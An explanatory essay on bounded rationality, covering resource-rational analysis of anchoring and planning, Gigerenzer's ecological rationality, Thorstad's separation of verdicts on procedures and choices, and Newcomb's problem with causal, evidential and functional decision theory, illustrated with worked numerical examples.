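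People's estimates do have this flaw, which psychologists call the anchoring bias. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates, though the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the answer.

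In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder (2017) argues that the bias can be a reasonable compromise between accuracy and time. The model accounts for ten findings about anchoring, including that the bias grows when people know less about the quantity they are estimating. It doesn't explain why anyone would start from a random number on a wheel. But in ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a quantity is above or below 50 usually has a reason for mentioning 50, so starting there is often sensible.

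If the compromise is rational, people should adjust their first guess less when slowness is penalized and more when errors are. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this with predictions about buses. Participants saw a bus timetable, ten examples of when the bus had actually left, and the time a passenger reached the stop, then predicted when the passenger would get on a bus. Each prediction could earn up to 100 points, which were worth money. In some rounds participants lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error. Each participant made 20 predictions under each of the four conditions: neither penalty, the time penalty, the error penalty, and both. The researchers excluded six people who had misunderstood the task and analyzed the other 24.

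The participants' predictions were too late when the delay was short and too early when it was long, as if they had started from a delay of about 7.5 minutes and moved only part of the way to the correct answer. The table shows what percentage of the way they moved.

| | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Time costs nothing | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costs points | 19.6% | 42.5% |

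Both costs had the predicted effect. The researchers inferred the starting point from the predictions, so they could not be sure that people began there. In a second experiment, they supplied the starting points, and the two costs had the same effects as before.

The table shows that people respond to penalties for time and errors in the right direction, but not that they adjust by the best amount. Even with unlimited time and a penalty for errors, they covered only 57.8 per cent of the distance. More thought could not have closed the whole gap, because the computer drew the correct departure time at random from the times still possible when the passenger arrived. Participants may also have wanted to finish and do something else. The experiment set how many points they lost per second, but it did not measure how much they valued their time.

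### Looking ahead

Planning is harder to study than guessing, because nobody can see which possibilities a person has considered. In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Frederick Callaway and colleagues (2022) had participants choose routes through a network of locations, each with a hidden gain or loss. Participants could click to reveal these amounts, but each click had a cost. The clicks showed how far ahead people looked, in what order, and when they stopped.

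Callaway and colleagues calculated the best way to plan, given the cost of looking. A simple rule, such as always exploring further along the route that looks best so far, was nearly optimal in some networks but not in others. People adapted their planning to the network. The optimal model described their planning better overall than any single simple rule did, but they departed from it in systematic ways. Callaway and colleagues suggest that these departures might come from mental limits that the model leaves out.

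Lieder and Griffiths give figures from earlier work with the same method. People achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible balance between the quality of their decisions and the time they spent, but their planning steps agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55 per cent of the time. So a person can plan quite differently from the optimal strategy and still do nearly as well, which makes the process harder to identify. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that when many procedures score almost equally well, evolution and learning do little to favour the best one.

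Paying for clicks also differs from thinking. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) studies people who were planning in their heads by choice. It uses a chess program to estimate how much a player could gain by thinking in each position, and compares this with how long players took in a large collection of online games. Players took longer over moves where thinking was more useful, and this was linked to their skill. Their times also reflected their uncertainty about the benefit of thinking and the drawback of using up their time. This is strong evidence that people's everyday thinking responds to its likely value. It doesn't show that they think for the right amount of time, because a player could respond to all these things and still take twice as long as she should over every move.

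Researchers are also extending resource-rational explanations to activities that people don't think of as making decisions. In *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026) offer one for reading.

People do worse when they have to decide for themselves whether they have found the answer. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Carsten Murawski and Peter Bossaerts (2016) gave people knapsack problems, in which each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The general problem is NP-hard.

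| Item | Weight | Value | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 30 | 5.0 |
| B | 5 | 24 | 4.8 |
| C | 5 | 23 | 4.6 |
| D | 4 | 12 | 3.0 |

A natural method is to pack the item with the most value for its weight, then the next best that still fits, and so on. This packs A and D, worth 42. The best choice is B and C, worth 47, so the method gets 89 per cent of the highest possible value. Someone who starts with A and D can't reach B and C by swapping one item at a time, because every swap either breaks the weight limit or lowers the total.

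Murawski and Bossaerts found that people's attempts shared some features with the methods computers use, but were also affected by memory limits. Only a minority found the best set. On problems that were harder by computer scientists' measures, people found the best set less often, but the value they packed came closer to the maximum. This can happen because a hard problem can have many sets nearly as good as the best one.

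The participants also kept working long after further effort had stopped helping. Those who had found the best set seemed not to know it, which is understandable, since checking that no better set exists may take as much work as finding the best one. Still, under resource-rational analysis, people who know when to stop should have stopped sooner. Lieder and Griffiths report a similar result for a much simpler task. People who judged whether more dots on a screen were moving left or right gathered more evidence than was best for earning points as fast as possible. So people who depart from the best balance sometimes think too much.

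### Ecological rationality

In all these studies, leaving something out saves effort but makes the answer worse. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues deny that the answer always gets worse. According to their theory of ecological rationality, a heuristic is rational if it suits the environment in which people use it. In the right environment, a procedure that ignores most of the information can be more accurate than one that uses all of it, so it can be the better choice even if thinking takes no effort.

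Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested simple and complex procedures on the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. They used the 83 cities with more than 100,000 people, and nine clues, such as whether a city was a state capital or had a football team in the top division. Their heuristic, Take The Best, goes through the clues from the most reliable to the least. It stops at the first clue that favours one city and ignores the rest. If only one city has a top football team, for example, and no better clue has separated the two, the heuristic picks that city. (If a person has heard of only one of the cities, it picks that one straight away.)

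They ran a computer simulation of people who knew different amounts about the cities. Take The Best was right in about two thirds of the comparisons. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighing all the clues, used more information but did no better. The simulation didn't test whether people actually use the heuristic. The simulated people also started with the right order of clues, which real people would have to learn.

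Learning is where ignoring information has its clearest advantage, because people often have to learn from few examples. A learner's estimates can go wrong in two ways. Bias is how far the estimate would be from the truth on average, over all the sets of examples that she might have happened to see. Variance is how much the estimate would change from one set of examples to another. If we measure error by its square, then

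expected error = bias² + variance.

Suppose Omar moves inland, where the barometer is less informative. On clear mornings, the chance of rain is 0.15 if the barometer is falling and 0.05 if it is steady. Leaving the umbrella at home is right in both cases, but Omar has to learn this from experience. In his first forty days there are 28 clear mornings, and the barometer is falling on only four of them.

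He could estimate the chance of rain on clear mornings with a falling barometer from those four mornings alone. This estimate is unbiased, but it varies a lot because it uses so few mornings. Or he could ignore the barometer and use the proportion of wet days among all 28 clear mornings. This estimate is too low on average, at about 0.06 instead of 0.15, but it varies much less.

| Mornings he uses | Bias² | Variance | Expected squared error |
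|---|---|---|---|
| The 4 clear, falling mornings | 0 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| All 28 clear mornings | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.009 |

Ignoring the barometer makes his estimate much more accurate and improves his choices. If he uses only the four mornings, there is a 48 per cent chance that at least one of them was wet. He would then put the chance of rain at 0.25 or more and take his umbrella on every such morning, losing half a unit each time. If he uses all 28 mornings, he will very rarely make this mistake.

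The advantage disappears as he learns more. With ten times as many mornings of each kind, the variance of the first estimate falls to about 0.003, while the bias in the second stays the same, so the barometer becomes worth using. This explains why simple procedures do best when experience is scarce. Simsek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, studied three kinds of simple heuristic, including those that use a single clue and those that check clues one at a time, and found that learners make substantial progress with only a few examples.

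But a more accurate estimate doesn't always lead to a better choice. At Omar's old home, the chance of rain on clear mornings with a falling barometer was 0.25. With the same 28 clear mornings, ignoring the barometer would still give the more accurate estimate, with an expected squared error of 0.032 against 0.047 for using only the four mornings when it was falling. But that estimate would average about 0.08, well below the 0.2 at which he should take the umbrella, so he would nearly always wrongly leave it behind. If he used only the four mornings, he would choose correctly 68 per cent of the time.

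Ignoring the barometer is also not the best he could do with his forty days. He could take a weighted average of the two estimates. With the right weights, the average would be at least as accurate as either estimate, because he could give all the weight to one of them. But to set the weights he would need some idea of how much barometers usually matter, and he would have to do more work. So the example shows that information can do harm when someone treats a small sample as a reliable guide, not that information is harmful in itself.

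For this reason, the two theories are closer than they appear. Lieder and Griffiths call theirs a non-standard version of ecological rationality. In its fullest form, it evaluates a heuristic by its average performance across all the environments consistent with what a person has learned. By this measure, ignoring a clue can be better even before counting the effort of using it. Their method has also produced heuristics of the kind Gigerenzer studies. For low-stakes choices between gambles in which one outcome is much more likely than the others, a computer search found a rule nobody had proposed before, which is to look only at what each gamble pays if the most likely outcome occurs and take the first gamble that pays enough. In a later experiment, people used this rule for just the kinds of problem where it is best.

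Researchers still dispute whether anyone can do the optimization outside the laboratory. In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, Harald Atmanspacher and colleagues point out that neither people deciding whom to marry or which job to take nor a researcher studying them can assign trustworthy probabilities to what might follow. Lieder and Griffiths admit that their methods for discovering heuristics have been used only on laboratory tasks with a simple and fully known structure.

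### Whether a cost can justify anything

Resource-rational analysis can explain away apparent mistakes, which worries even sympathetic critics. If a person seems to think too little, a researcher can assume that thinking is burdensome enough for her to make her behaviour optimal. In another commentary on the article, Christopher Bates and colleagues warn that without limits on what counts as a burden, the method can produce "just-so" stories.

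In the computer simulations in *Pause before action*, the best moment to stop thinking depends on the assumed penalty for time spent thinking. The benefit of thinking rises with time and then levels off, so if there is no penalty, more time never does any harm. If the penalty rises steadily, the benefit minus the penalty peaks and then declines.

In the bet on an event of probability 0.7, the best number of samples depends on how long each sample takes. When placing a bet took 10 seconds and drawing a sample took 1 second, one sample was best.

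| Time per sample | Best number of samples |
|---|---|
| More than 1.6 seconds | 0 |
| About 0.3 to 1.6 seconds | 1 |
| About 0.2 to 0.3 seconds | 3 |
| Less than that | 5 or more |

A researcher who can choose the sampling time freely can therefore justify guessing, deliberating at length, and many behaviours in between. The researcher still can't justify every behaviour. Someone who regularly bets against the likelier event and wins only 45 per cent of the time would do better to guess, which takes no thought.

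A sampling time that fits one result can fail to fit the next. Suppose a person draws one sample per bet when each bet takes 10 seconds. If she is choosing optimally, a sample must take her between 0.3 and 1.6 seconds. If each bet takes a minute instead, extra samples reduce the number of bets by a smaller proportion, and she should draw at least three for any sampling time in that range. If she still draws only one, no single sampling time makes both choices optimal. A defender could reply that samples take her longer when the bets are slow, but if the assumed sampling time can change with every result, the charge is fair.

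Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, distinguishes using optimality as a research method from claiming that people are resource-rational. He objects that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes move from the first to the second. In their reply, Lieder and Griffiths accept that their method could not prove people resource-rational, that its successes show only that it is useful, and that people may be far from rational in some situations. Resource-rational analysis can work as a method even with a good deal of guesswork about costs, because researchers can use wrong predictions to improve their guesses. But to conclude that people come close to the best choice, researchers need to know the actual costs.

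Bates and colleagues would restrict researchers to one kind of limit, the amount of information that a mental system such as visual memory can transmit. Lieder and Griffiths reply that a shortage of time differs from a shortage of memory, and they prefer to measure each limit independently. Researchers can take some figures from physiology, such as how fast nerves conduct signals, and get others from tests that isolate a single ability and give people good reason to do their best. Where no measurement exists, Lieder and Griffiths would judge a model by how well it predicts results that the researcher did not use to set its limits. They concede that mental limits are still difficult to measure, and that researchers often estimate them from the behaviour they want to explain.

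A researcher could measure how long each sample takes in a separate task, by paying people to imagine single outcomes as fast as they can. Suppose one woman takes a second for each. Before she places any bets, the researcher can predict that she will use one sample when bets take 10 seconds and five when they take a minute, and so win 58 per cent of the fast bets and 63 per cent of the slow ones. If she wins 58 per cent of both, she is thinking too little about the slow bets. The researcher can't explain away the result by assuming a different sampling time, because the separate task has already measured it.

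## When a good procedure produces a bad choice

When a woman who draws too few samples loses a bet, we can blame the way she decides. It is harder to say what went wrong when people decide in the best way they can and still make a bad choice, as Omar does on clear mornings when the barometer is falling. Thorstad examines this problem using the example of booking a hotel room for a conference.

### The hotel booking

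The shopper satisfices, booking the first room that meets every limit she has set. Thorstad gives the limits and outlines the two rooms, and the table adds the remaining details.

| | Her limit | Room she passes over | Room she books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Under $150 | $100 | $149 |
| Distance | At most 5 miles | 6 miles | 5 miles |
| Stars | At least 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Breakfast | At least continental | Full | Continental |
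| Rewards programme | None set | Excellent | None |

Her limits are all or nothing, so a room at $149 counts the same as one at $1. She ignores anything without a limit, such as the rewards programme. A strength in one respect can't make up for a weakness in another, so she would refuse a room without breakfast even if the money she saved would buy the best breakfast in town.

Suppose the room she passes over is worth $80 more to her than its price, and the room she books is worth only $15 more than its price. She has read both listings, so she isn't missing any information. If someone pointed out the difference, she would probably change her mind.

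Her way of choosing may still have been the best one available. Suppose comparing every room in the city would, on average, find her one worth $75 more than its price, but would take two hours, which she values at $40. Satisficing finds a room worth $50 more than its price on average, and takes fifteen minutes, which she values at $5. After subtracting the value of her time, she averages $45 by satisficing and $35 by comparing everything, so satisficing is the better of the two methods even though she was unlucky this time.

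Four claims about the booking all seem plausible.

1. Satisficing was a rational way for her to choose, and she did it properly.
2. A choice is rational if it results from rational deliberation.
3. A choice is rational only if no other option has a higher expected utility.
4. She had seen a room with a higher expected utility than the one she booked.

Claims 1 and 2 imply that the booking was rational, and claims 3 and 4 imply that it was not. The economist Frank Knight seemed content with both conclusions. In 1921 he wrote that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" if finding the best choice is more trouble than it is worth. Thorstad thinks most philosophers will want to avoid this paradox, but he also wants a solution to explain why people are tempted to talk like Knight and what they get right.

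### Judging the choice by the deliberation

Simon's later work suggests giving up claim 3. *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality* (1976) defines behaviour as procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". Substantive rationality is the extent to which an agent chooses appropriate actions, however she arrives at them. If satisficing was an appropriate way to deliberate, the booking was procedurally rational, and on this view nothing was wrong with it.

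The argument for this answer is that a shortage of time or attention affects how long the shopper should search, but not which room is better for her. Judging her booking only by the room therefore ignores these limits. Since a theory of bounded rationality should take them into account, it should evaluate her booking by the deliberation behind it. Thorstad calls this "the way of indirection" and reports that most theorists of bounded rationality have followed Simon in taking it.

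The last step of the argument is open to doubt. A theory can take the shopper's limits into account by judging her deliberation, without applying the same verdict to her booking. In a 1978 passage quoted in *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*, Simon described procedural rationality differently, as the effectiveness of the procedures people use to choose actions, given their powers and limitations. Under this definition, procedures are rational or not, and whether the shopper's booking is rational is a separate question.

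On a strict version of indirection, a choice or belief is rational if and only if it comes from a rational process. This view also has trouble with people who think too much. In an example from *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*, Gertrude runs security at a shop and has seventeen hours of video of a customer called Bonnie. After one hour she has extremely convincing evidence that Bonnie has been stealing, but she watches the other sixteen hours before deciding. She has wasted her time, but her belief that Bonnie is a thief has excellent support, and it would be odd to call it irrational because she took too long to form it.

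### Lowering the standard

In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote proposed a different change to claim 3. Under his theory, which he called satisficing consequentialism, an act is right if its results are good enough, even if another act would have had better results. Thorstad sets aside the difference between right and rational acts when he discusses the theory, and so treats it as a standard for rational choice. By that standard, the shopper's booking was rational if a barely acceptable room is good enough.

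Slote's theory makes satisficing a criterion, whereas Simon introduced it as a procedure, and a person can adopt either without the other. The hotel shopper uses the procedure because she gets more on average that way, which is a maximizing reason. Someone who accepted Slote's criterion could still search for the best room, since the best room is good enough if any room is.

Thorstad uses the example of shopping for artisanal vinegar to show the appeal of a lower standard. A shopper can easily find an affordable bottle with the right flavour, but finding the best one might take half an hour. If a rational shopper has to buy the best bottle, she must either spend the half hour or run a substantial risk of choosing wrongly. This requirement seems too demanding. A defender of the maximizing criterion can reply that the risk is worth running, because taking a good bottle quickly is the best way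 to shop for vinegar by that same criterion.

Slote's own example is less favourable to his view. A woman selling her house asks a price she finds satisfactory, say $300,000, though she could get $320,000 with no extra delay or uncertainty. When someone asks why she doesn't ask for more, she answers that she is a satisficer and $300,000 is good enough. Slote's criterion allows her to refuse the extra $20,000.

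Thorstad thinks the seller's choice seems acceptable only because the example is hard to imagine as described. In real life, a higher price might put buyers off or attract greedy relatives. Without such complications, the seller is turning down free money. If she doesn't want to spend it, she could give it to charity. If she thinks the buyer would make better use of it, leaving it with the buyer may be the best option, in which case she isn't settling for less than the best.

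The home-seller also can't justify her choice by the effort it saves. She already knows that the higher price is available, so refusing it saves her no thought, whereas the hotel shopper saves an hour and three quarters by not comparing every room. Saving effort can justify satisficing as a procedure without justifying it as a criterion. According to Thorstad, these difficulties have led many philosophers to reinterpret the theory, for example as a claim about which dispositions are virtuous.

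The lower criterion also makes it hard to explain why people who realize they have booked the wrong room usually think they have made a mistake. If the shopper's booking was rational because it was good enough, she should be able to stand by it when a friend mentions the other room. A defender can explain why she may switch, since both rooms were permissible, but not why she would think her first booking was a mistake.

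### Separate verdicts

Thorstad keeps the maximizing criterion and gives up claim 2. His answer is level separation, which he also used against the regress. Here it means comparing the booking only with other bookings, and satisficing only with other ways of deliberating. The same test applies to metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking.

| What we judge | What she did | Alternative | Verdict |
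|---|---|---|---|
| The booking | $15 room | $80 room | Irrational |
| The deliberation | Satisficing, averaging $45 | Comparing every room, averaging $35 | Rational |

This applies Bales's distinction between a criterion and a procedure to rationality and extends it to more levels. The verdicts on the deliberation and the choice can differ because the effort of searching makes a way of deliberating worse but doesn't make a room worse. So the shopper deliberated rationally even though the booking was irrational.

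Knight's remark stops being a paradox if "rational" describes the deliberation and "irrational" describes the act. Thorstad thinks people talk like Knight because philosophers have paid most attention to acts, so someone who wants to point out that the shopper deliberated well is tempted to say that she acted well too. He thinks theorists should instead give the rationality of procedures at least as much attention as the rationality of the acts they produce.

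### The bat and the ball

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many highly intelligent people answer 10 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

According to the explanation Thorstad uses, people replace "$1.00 more than the ball" with "$1.00" and subtract. This gives the wrong answer here, but it doesn't follow that they should have stopped to check it. They probably felt some doubt, as people do about other problems with a tempting wrong answer. But someone who always acted on such doubts would spend a lot of time checking answers that were right.

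Suppose a woman faces 100 small problems, and her quick answers to 5 of them are wrong. She loses 4 units of utility for each wrong answer and 1 unit for each answer she checks. She feels strong doubt about 3 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones, and slight doubt about the other 2 wrong answers and 20 other right ones.

| When she checks | Answers checked | Errors left | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
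| Never | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| When she feels strong doubt | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| When she feels any doubt | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Her best policy is to check only when her doubt is strong, and this policy leaves two errors. If her answer to the bat-and-ball problem is one of them, she has controlled her thinking rationally but reasoned badly and reached a false answer. The best policy depends on the stakes, so if she lost more than 11 units per error, she should check whenever she felt any doubt.

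Level separation allows us to say all of this, but indirection has more difficulty. A defender of Simon might say that the answer was irrational because subtracting $1.00 was not appropriate deliberation, which seems correct. But control produces deliberation much as deliberation produces an answer. If an answer inherits its status from the deliberation, it is unclear why the deliberation shouldn't inherit its status from the control. Rational control would then make the subtraction rational, and also the belief that the ball costs 10 cents.

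Lowering the standard doesn't help much either. If an error of 5 cents is good enough, people have no reason to withdraw the answer when someone shows them the arithmetic, yet they do. If it isn't good enough, the answer fails the lower standard too.

The example assumes that people control their thinking rationally, and Thorstad cites two pieces of evidence for this. When researchers change the numbers in the puzzle, people tend not to make the mistake, which suggests that they let few bad answers through. Differences between people also depend on things that should matter, such as how much doubt a person needs before she checks. This evidence fits the assumption, but it doesn't show that people check as often as they should. Showing that would require knowing how much errors harm them and how much effort checking takes.

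### The mother who borrows too much

Thorstad describes a higher-stakes case, in which a mother takes out too large a loan. She is busy at work and thinking about how to buy food, educate her children and keep the lights on. She gives the loan little thought, cannot repay it, and loses the family's home.

The case draws on research into how poverty affects thinking. *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn* describes a study in which people imagined that their car needed a $1,500 repair and then did a reasoning task. Those with enough money did as well as usual, while those who were struggling did worse. The proposed explanation is that they were still working out how to pay for the car. The researchers compared them to an air traffic controller who concentrates on two planes that might collide and neglects the others. The mother may likewise be right to give most of her attention to this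 week's bills, even though this makes her likely to underestimate next year's debt.

If she deliberated rationally, indirection implies that taking the loan was rational. Slote's criterion probably implies that it was not, because a loan likely to lose the family its home isn't good enough. In that case, rational deliberation has led to an act that is irrational even by Slote's lower standard, so lowering the standard has not removed the problem.

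Thorstad says that the mother deliberated rationally but borrowed irrationally. He argues that taking the loan was irrational because her family can blame her for it, and she would not be blameworthy if she had acted rationally. Many people will doubt that the family can fairly blame her, given what else she had to think about. But Thorstad doesn't need to appeal to blame. If she knew the terms of the loan and her own income, and these made a smaller loan the better choice, the maximizing criterion counts the larger one as a mistake.

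Which verdict people emphasize can matter in practice. Thorstad imagines someone who thinks it unjust for people to lose their homes unless their own irrational choices caused it. If he considers the loan, he will conclude that the mother has only herself to blame, but if he considers how she divided her attention, he will conclude that she chose as well as she could and that it is unjust to leave her homeless.

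### Whether split verdicts can guide anyone

Suppose the hotel shopper asks what she should do. According to level separation, she should satisfice with a five-mile limit, and she should also book the room six miles away. She can't do both, because her limit excludes that room, so it seems that she can't use the theory to decide what to do.

Thorstad's approach suggests that one verdict is about how to look for a room and the other is about which room to book. At the start she has seen no rooms, so only the verdict about how to look can guide her. After she has booked, a colleague points out the room she passed over. The colleague has already done the thinking, so she no longer needs to count that effort, and she should switch if cancelling costs her less than $65.

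The difficulty arises when the room six miles away is on her screen. If she notices that it is better than anything she can expect to find by searching further, she should drop the limit and book it. If she doesn't notice, she should still book it, but she can't use this fact. So she never has to choose between two verdicts she knows. The objection is right that the verdict in favor of booking the room is sometimes no help when she needs it. It is more useful afterwards, when she can correct the booking or set a wider limit for next time.

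Jeremy Shipley raises a related question in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, a collection of responses to Thorstad's later work. He imagines a magistrate who must rule on hate speech that causes serious harm and contributes nothing to honest debate. The magistrate may not be able to do what is best in this case while also following the best general principle of justice. Shipley asks whether such tension is "a feature or a bug", and suggests that the answer may depend on whether we expect a moral theory to reveal dilemmas or to resolve them. Level separation only reveals them, so it doesn't give a single verdict on the search and booking together.

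*The zetetic turn and the procedural turn* argues that we should at least stress our evaluation of the process. Its example is Fatima, a working mother with unpaid bills and a nearly empty petrol tank. In the supermarket she recognizes one brand of beans and so judges it to be better value. Suppose that brand costs $1.20 for 400 grams, and another costs $1.25 for 500 grams. She has noticed the prices and weights but hasn't done the division, which would show that the other brand is cheaper by weight. Her evidence contradicts her belief, but she could have avoided the mistake only by using attention that she needed for more important problems, so it would be uncharitable to dwell on the belief. This is a good reason for other people to describe her fairly, but Fatima can't use it to decide which beans to buy.

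### *Inquiry Under Bounds* and its critics

Thorstad's *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024) makes level separation part of a wider theory of how people should inquire given their limits. His summary in *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)* adds two conditions. First, an act is rational only if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right, so a shopper who booked the $80 room by clicking on the wrong listing would have done the right thing, but not rationally. Second, what is right depends on the agent's total evidence, not on her beliefs or on how things turn out.

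Total evidence makes it harder to defend Fatima's procedure as rational. The prices and weights already imply that the second brand is cheaper. If we judge her options by everything her evidence implies, her best procedure was to pick the second brand without calculating, rather than rely on recognition, because she would have got the cheaper beans for no effort. To call her reliance on recognition rational, we have to judge her procedure by what she had worked out, while still judging her belief by everything her evidence supports. We would then be applying the same maximizing criterion at both levels, but with different probabilities. The book does discuss how much people must work out from their evidence. According to *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)*, Thorstad uses chess to argue that his theory can set a precise and plausible requirement.

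When people break the usual rules for belief and preference, theorists have tended either to call the people irrational or to reject the rules. In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)* (2024), Thorstad does neither, and says that he blames "attitudes rather than agents". A belief or preference may be irrational even though the person could have avoided it only by inquiring irrationally. This view fits Fatima's case well, but fits less easily with his earlier claim that the mother who borrowed too much was herself blameworthy.

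Shipley supports the separation between inquiry and belief by arguing that a belief is supposed to match the world, so only evidence can count in its favour. Similarly, blame is fitting only for the guilty, however useful it might be to blame someone else. This helps explain why "10 cents" is an irrational answer even if the person was right not to check it. But the argument doesn't extend to the hotel booking, because booking a room is an act, and Thorstad judges both the act and the search by their expected results. The case for separating the act from the search has to rest on the difference between the options at each level.

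Alexandra Peláez, another contributor to the symposium, thinks the book leaves out standards that belong to inquiry itself. Someone who investigates a conspiracy theory may be wasting her time, but she can still do it well or badly, depending on how she treats sources and counterevidence. Thorstad replies that an inquiry can be good of its kind without being rational, and that his theory can allow for this, which would add one more verdict on the inquirer.

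Z Quanbeck's objection is more damaging, because it casts doubt on the claim that people who use heuristics deliberate rationally. On Thorstad's theory, a way of inquiring is rational only if it is the best one, all values considered. Few people meet that standard, since most could do more good by looking into how to help others than by reading about celebrities. Quanbeck would add less demanding standards, so that an inquiry could be rational as a way of forming accurate beliefs, or of serving the inquirer's own goals, even if it was not the best use of her time. Thorstad doubts that extra standards would make life easier. He could learn more by copying the philosopher Derek Parfit, who ate cold meals and read philosophy while brushing his teeth, but he would rather eat a good meal and brush his teeth without reading.

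The hotel shopper faces a smaller version of Quanbeck's problem. Suppose a six-mile limit would have averaged $47 instead of $45. Her procedure was then irrational too by a maximizing criterion, so her case no longer shows a rational procedure leading to an irrational act. Almost any heuristic people actually use could be improved a little in this way.

Thorstad answers that every maximizing theory is hard to comply with, and that people can often find good options even when they can't find the best. He also mentions treating rationality as a matter of degree. Suppose we measure it by how much of the available value a person obtains. The shopper's search was then nearly as rational as it could have been, since it got her $45 out of $47. Her booking was much less rational, since it got her $15 out of $80. The home-seller who refuses $20,000 still falls short for no reason. This measure keeps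 the contrast between a good procedure and a bad choice, but we can no longer call the procedure simply rational.

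## When others respond to how an agent decides

The hotel shopper books the first room under $150 that meets her other limits, and the room she booked cost $149. Suppose the hotel set that price because it had learned how she shops, and would have charged $120 if it had expected her to compare every room. Her way of choosing then raised the price by $29 before she looked at any listings.

In the earlier umbrella example, Omar's rule about clouds could lose value through the choices it led to, and Ruth's arithmetic through the effort it took, but neither procedure affected the weather. When other people respond to how an agent decides, her procedure also affects which options she gets. A procedure that always picks the best option in front of her can then leave her worse off.

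### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with exact odds. An agent finds two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time has already predicted her choice. Before going away, he put the million in box B if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

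Philosophers call people who take only box B one-boxers, and people who take both boxes two-boxers. We can treat each dollar as one unit of utility.

| | Predictor right (0.99) | Predictor wrong (0.01) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers do better on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

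But there is a simple argument for taking both boxes. If the million is in box B, the agent gets $1,001,000 by taking both and $1,000,000 by taking one. If box B is empty, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. Nothing she does now can move the money, so she is $1,000 better off with both boxes in either case.

The basic formula for expected utility uses the same probability for a state, p(S), whichever option the agent chooses. It doesn't settle what she should do when her choice is evidence about the state. For example, taking both boxes is evidence that box B is empty. Evidential decision theory replaces p(S) with the probability of S given that she chooses the option. Her expected utilities are then the averages in the table, so under this theory she should take only box B.

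Under causal decision theory, she uses the probability that S would hold if she chose the option, counting only what her choice would cause. Her choice doesn't affect what is in box B, so the probability q that the box is full is the same for both options. Taking only box B is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so she should take both.

Evidential decision theory looks worse in another example, the smoking lesion. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion makes people want to smoke. Cancer develops in 99 per cent of people with the lesion and 1 per cent of people without it. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth 1,000,000. If 80 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of non-smokers have the lesion, about 21 per cent of smokers avoid cancer, compared with 79 per cent of non-smokers. By the evidential calculation, smoking is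 worth about 207,000 and refraining about 794,000, so the agent should refrain, even though refraining does nothing to protect her from cancer. A causal theorist would smoke. Some versions of evidential decision theory avoid this result, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that these versions also favour taking both boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory. An agent who follows it treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, both will give 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048. Similarly, when the agent imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw this and left box B empty, so she takes only box B. She chooses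 to smoke, however, because a lesion contains no model of her decision, and she therefore imagines the same risk of cancer whether or not she smokes.

The theories also differ in a version where both boxes are transparent. Suppose the agent can see the million in box B.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Take both | Take both | Smoke |
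| Evidential | Take only B | Take both | Refrain |
| Functional | Take only B | Take only B | Smoke |

An evidential theorist who can see inside both boxes takes both, because her choice gives her no further evidence about what they contain. The predictor can foresee this, so she will usually find box B empty.

### Why a two-boxer might want to be a one-boxer

A causal theorist can defend taking both boxes and still want to be a one-boxer. Suppose a predictor will examine her and then fill the boxes on Tuesday, and she will choose on Wednesday. On Monday she can buy a pill that will make her take only box B. Taking the pill would cause the predictor to expect that choice, and so probably to put the million in box B. Her expected payoff is $990,000 with the pill and $11,000 without it, so by causal decision theory she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it.

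If she has not taken the pill by Wednesday, she can no longer influence the predictor, and by the same theory she should take both boxes. The two recommendations are consistent because they concern different acts at different times. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) makes the same point about an agent that can rewrite its own decision rule. If the agent expects to face Newcomb's problem and cares only about money, causal reasoning will lead it to change the rule. It would have no such reason to make itself refrain from smoking, because the change would not remove the lesion.

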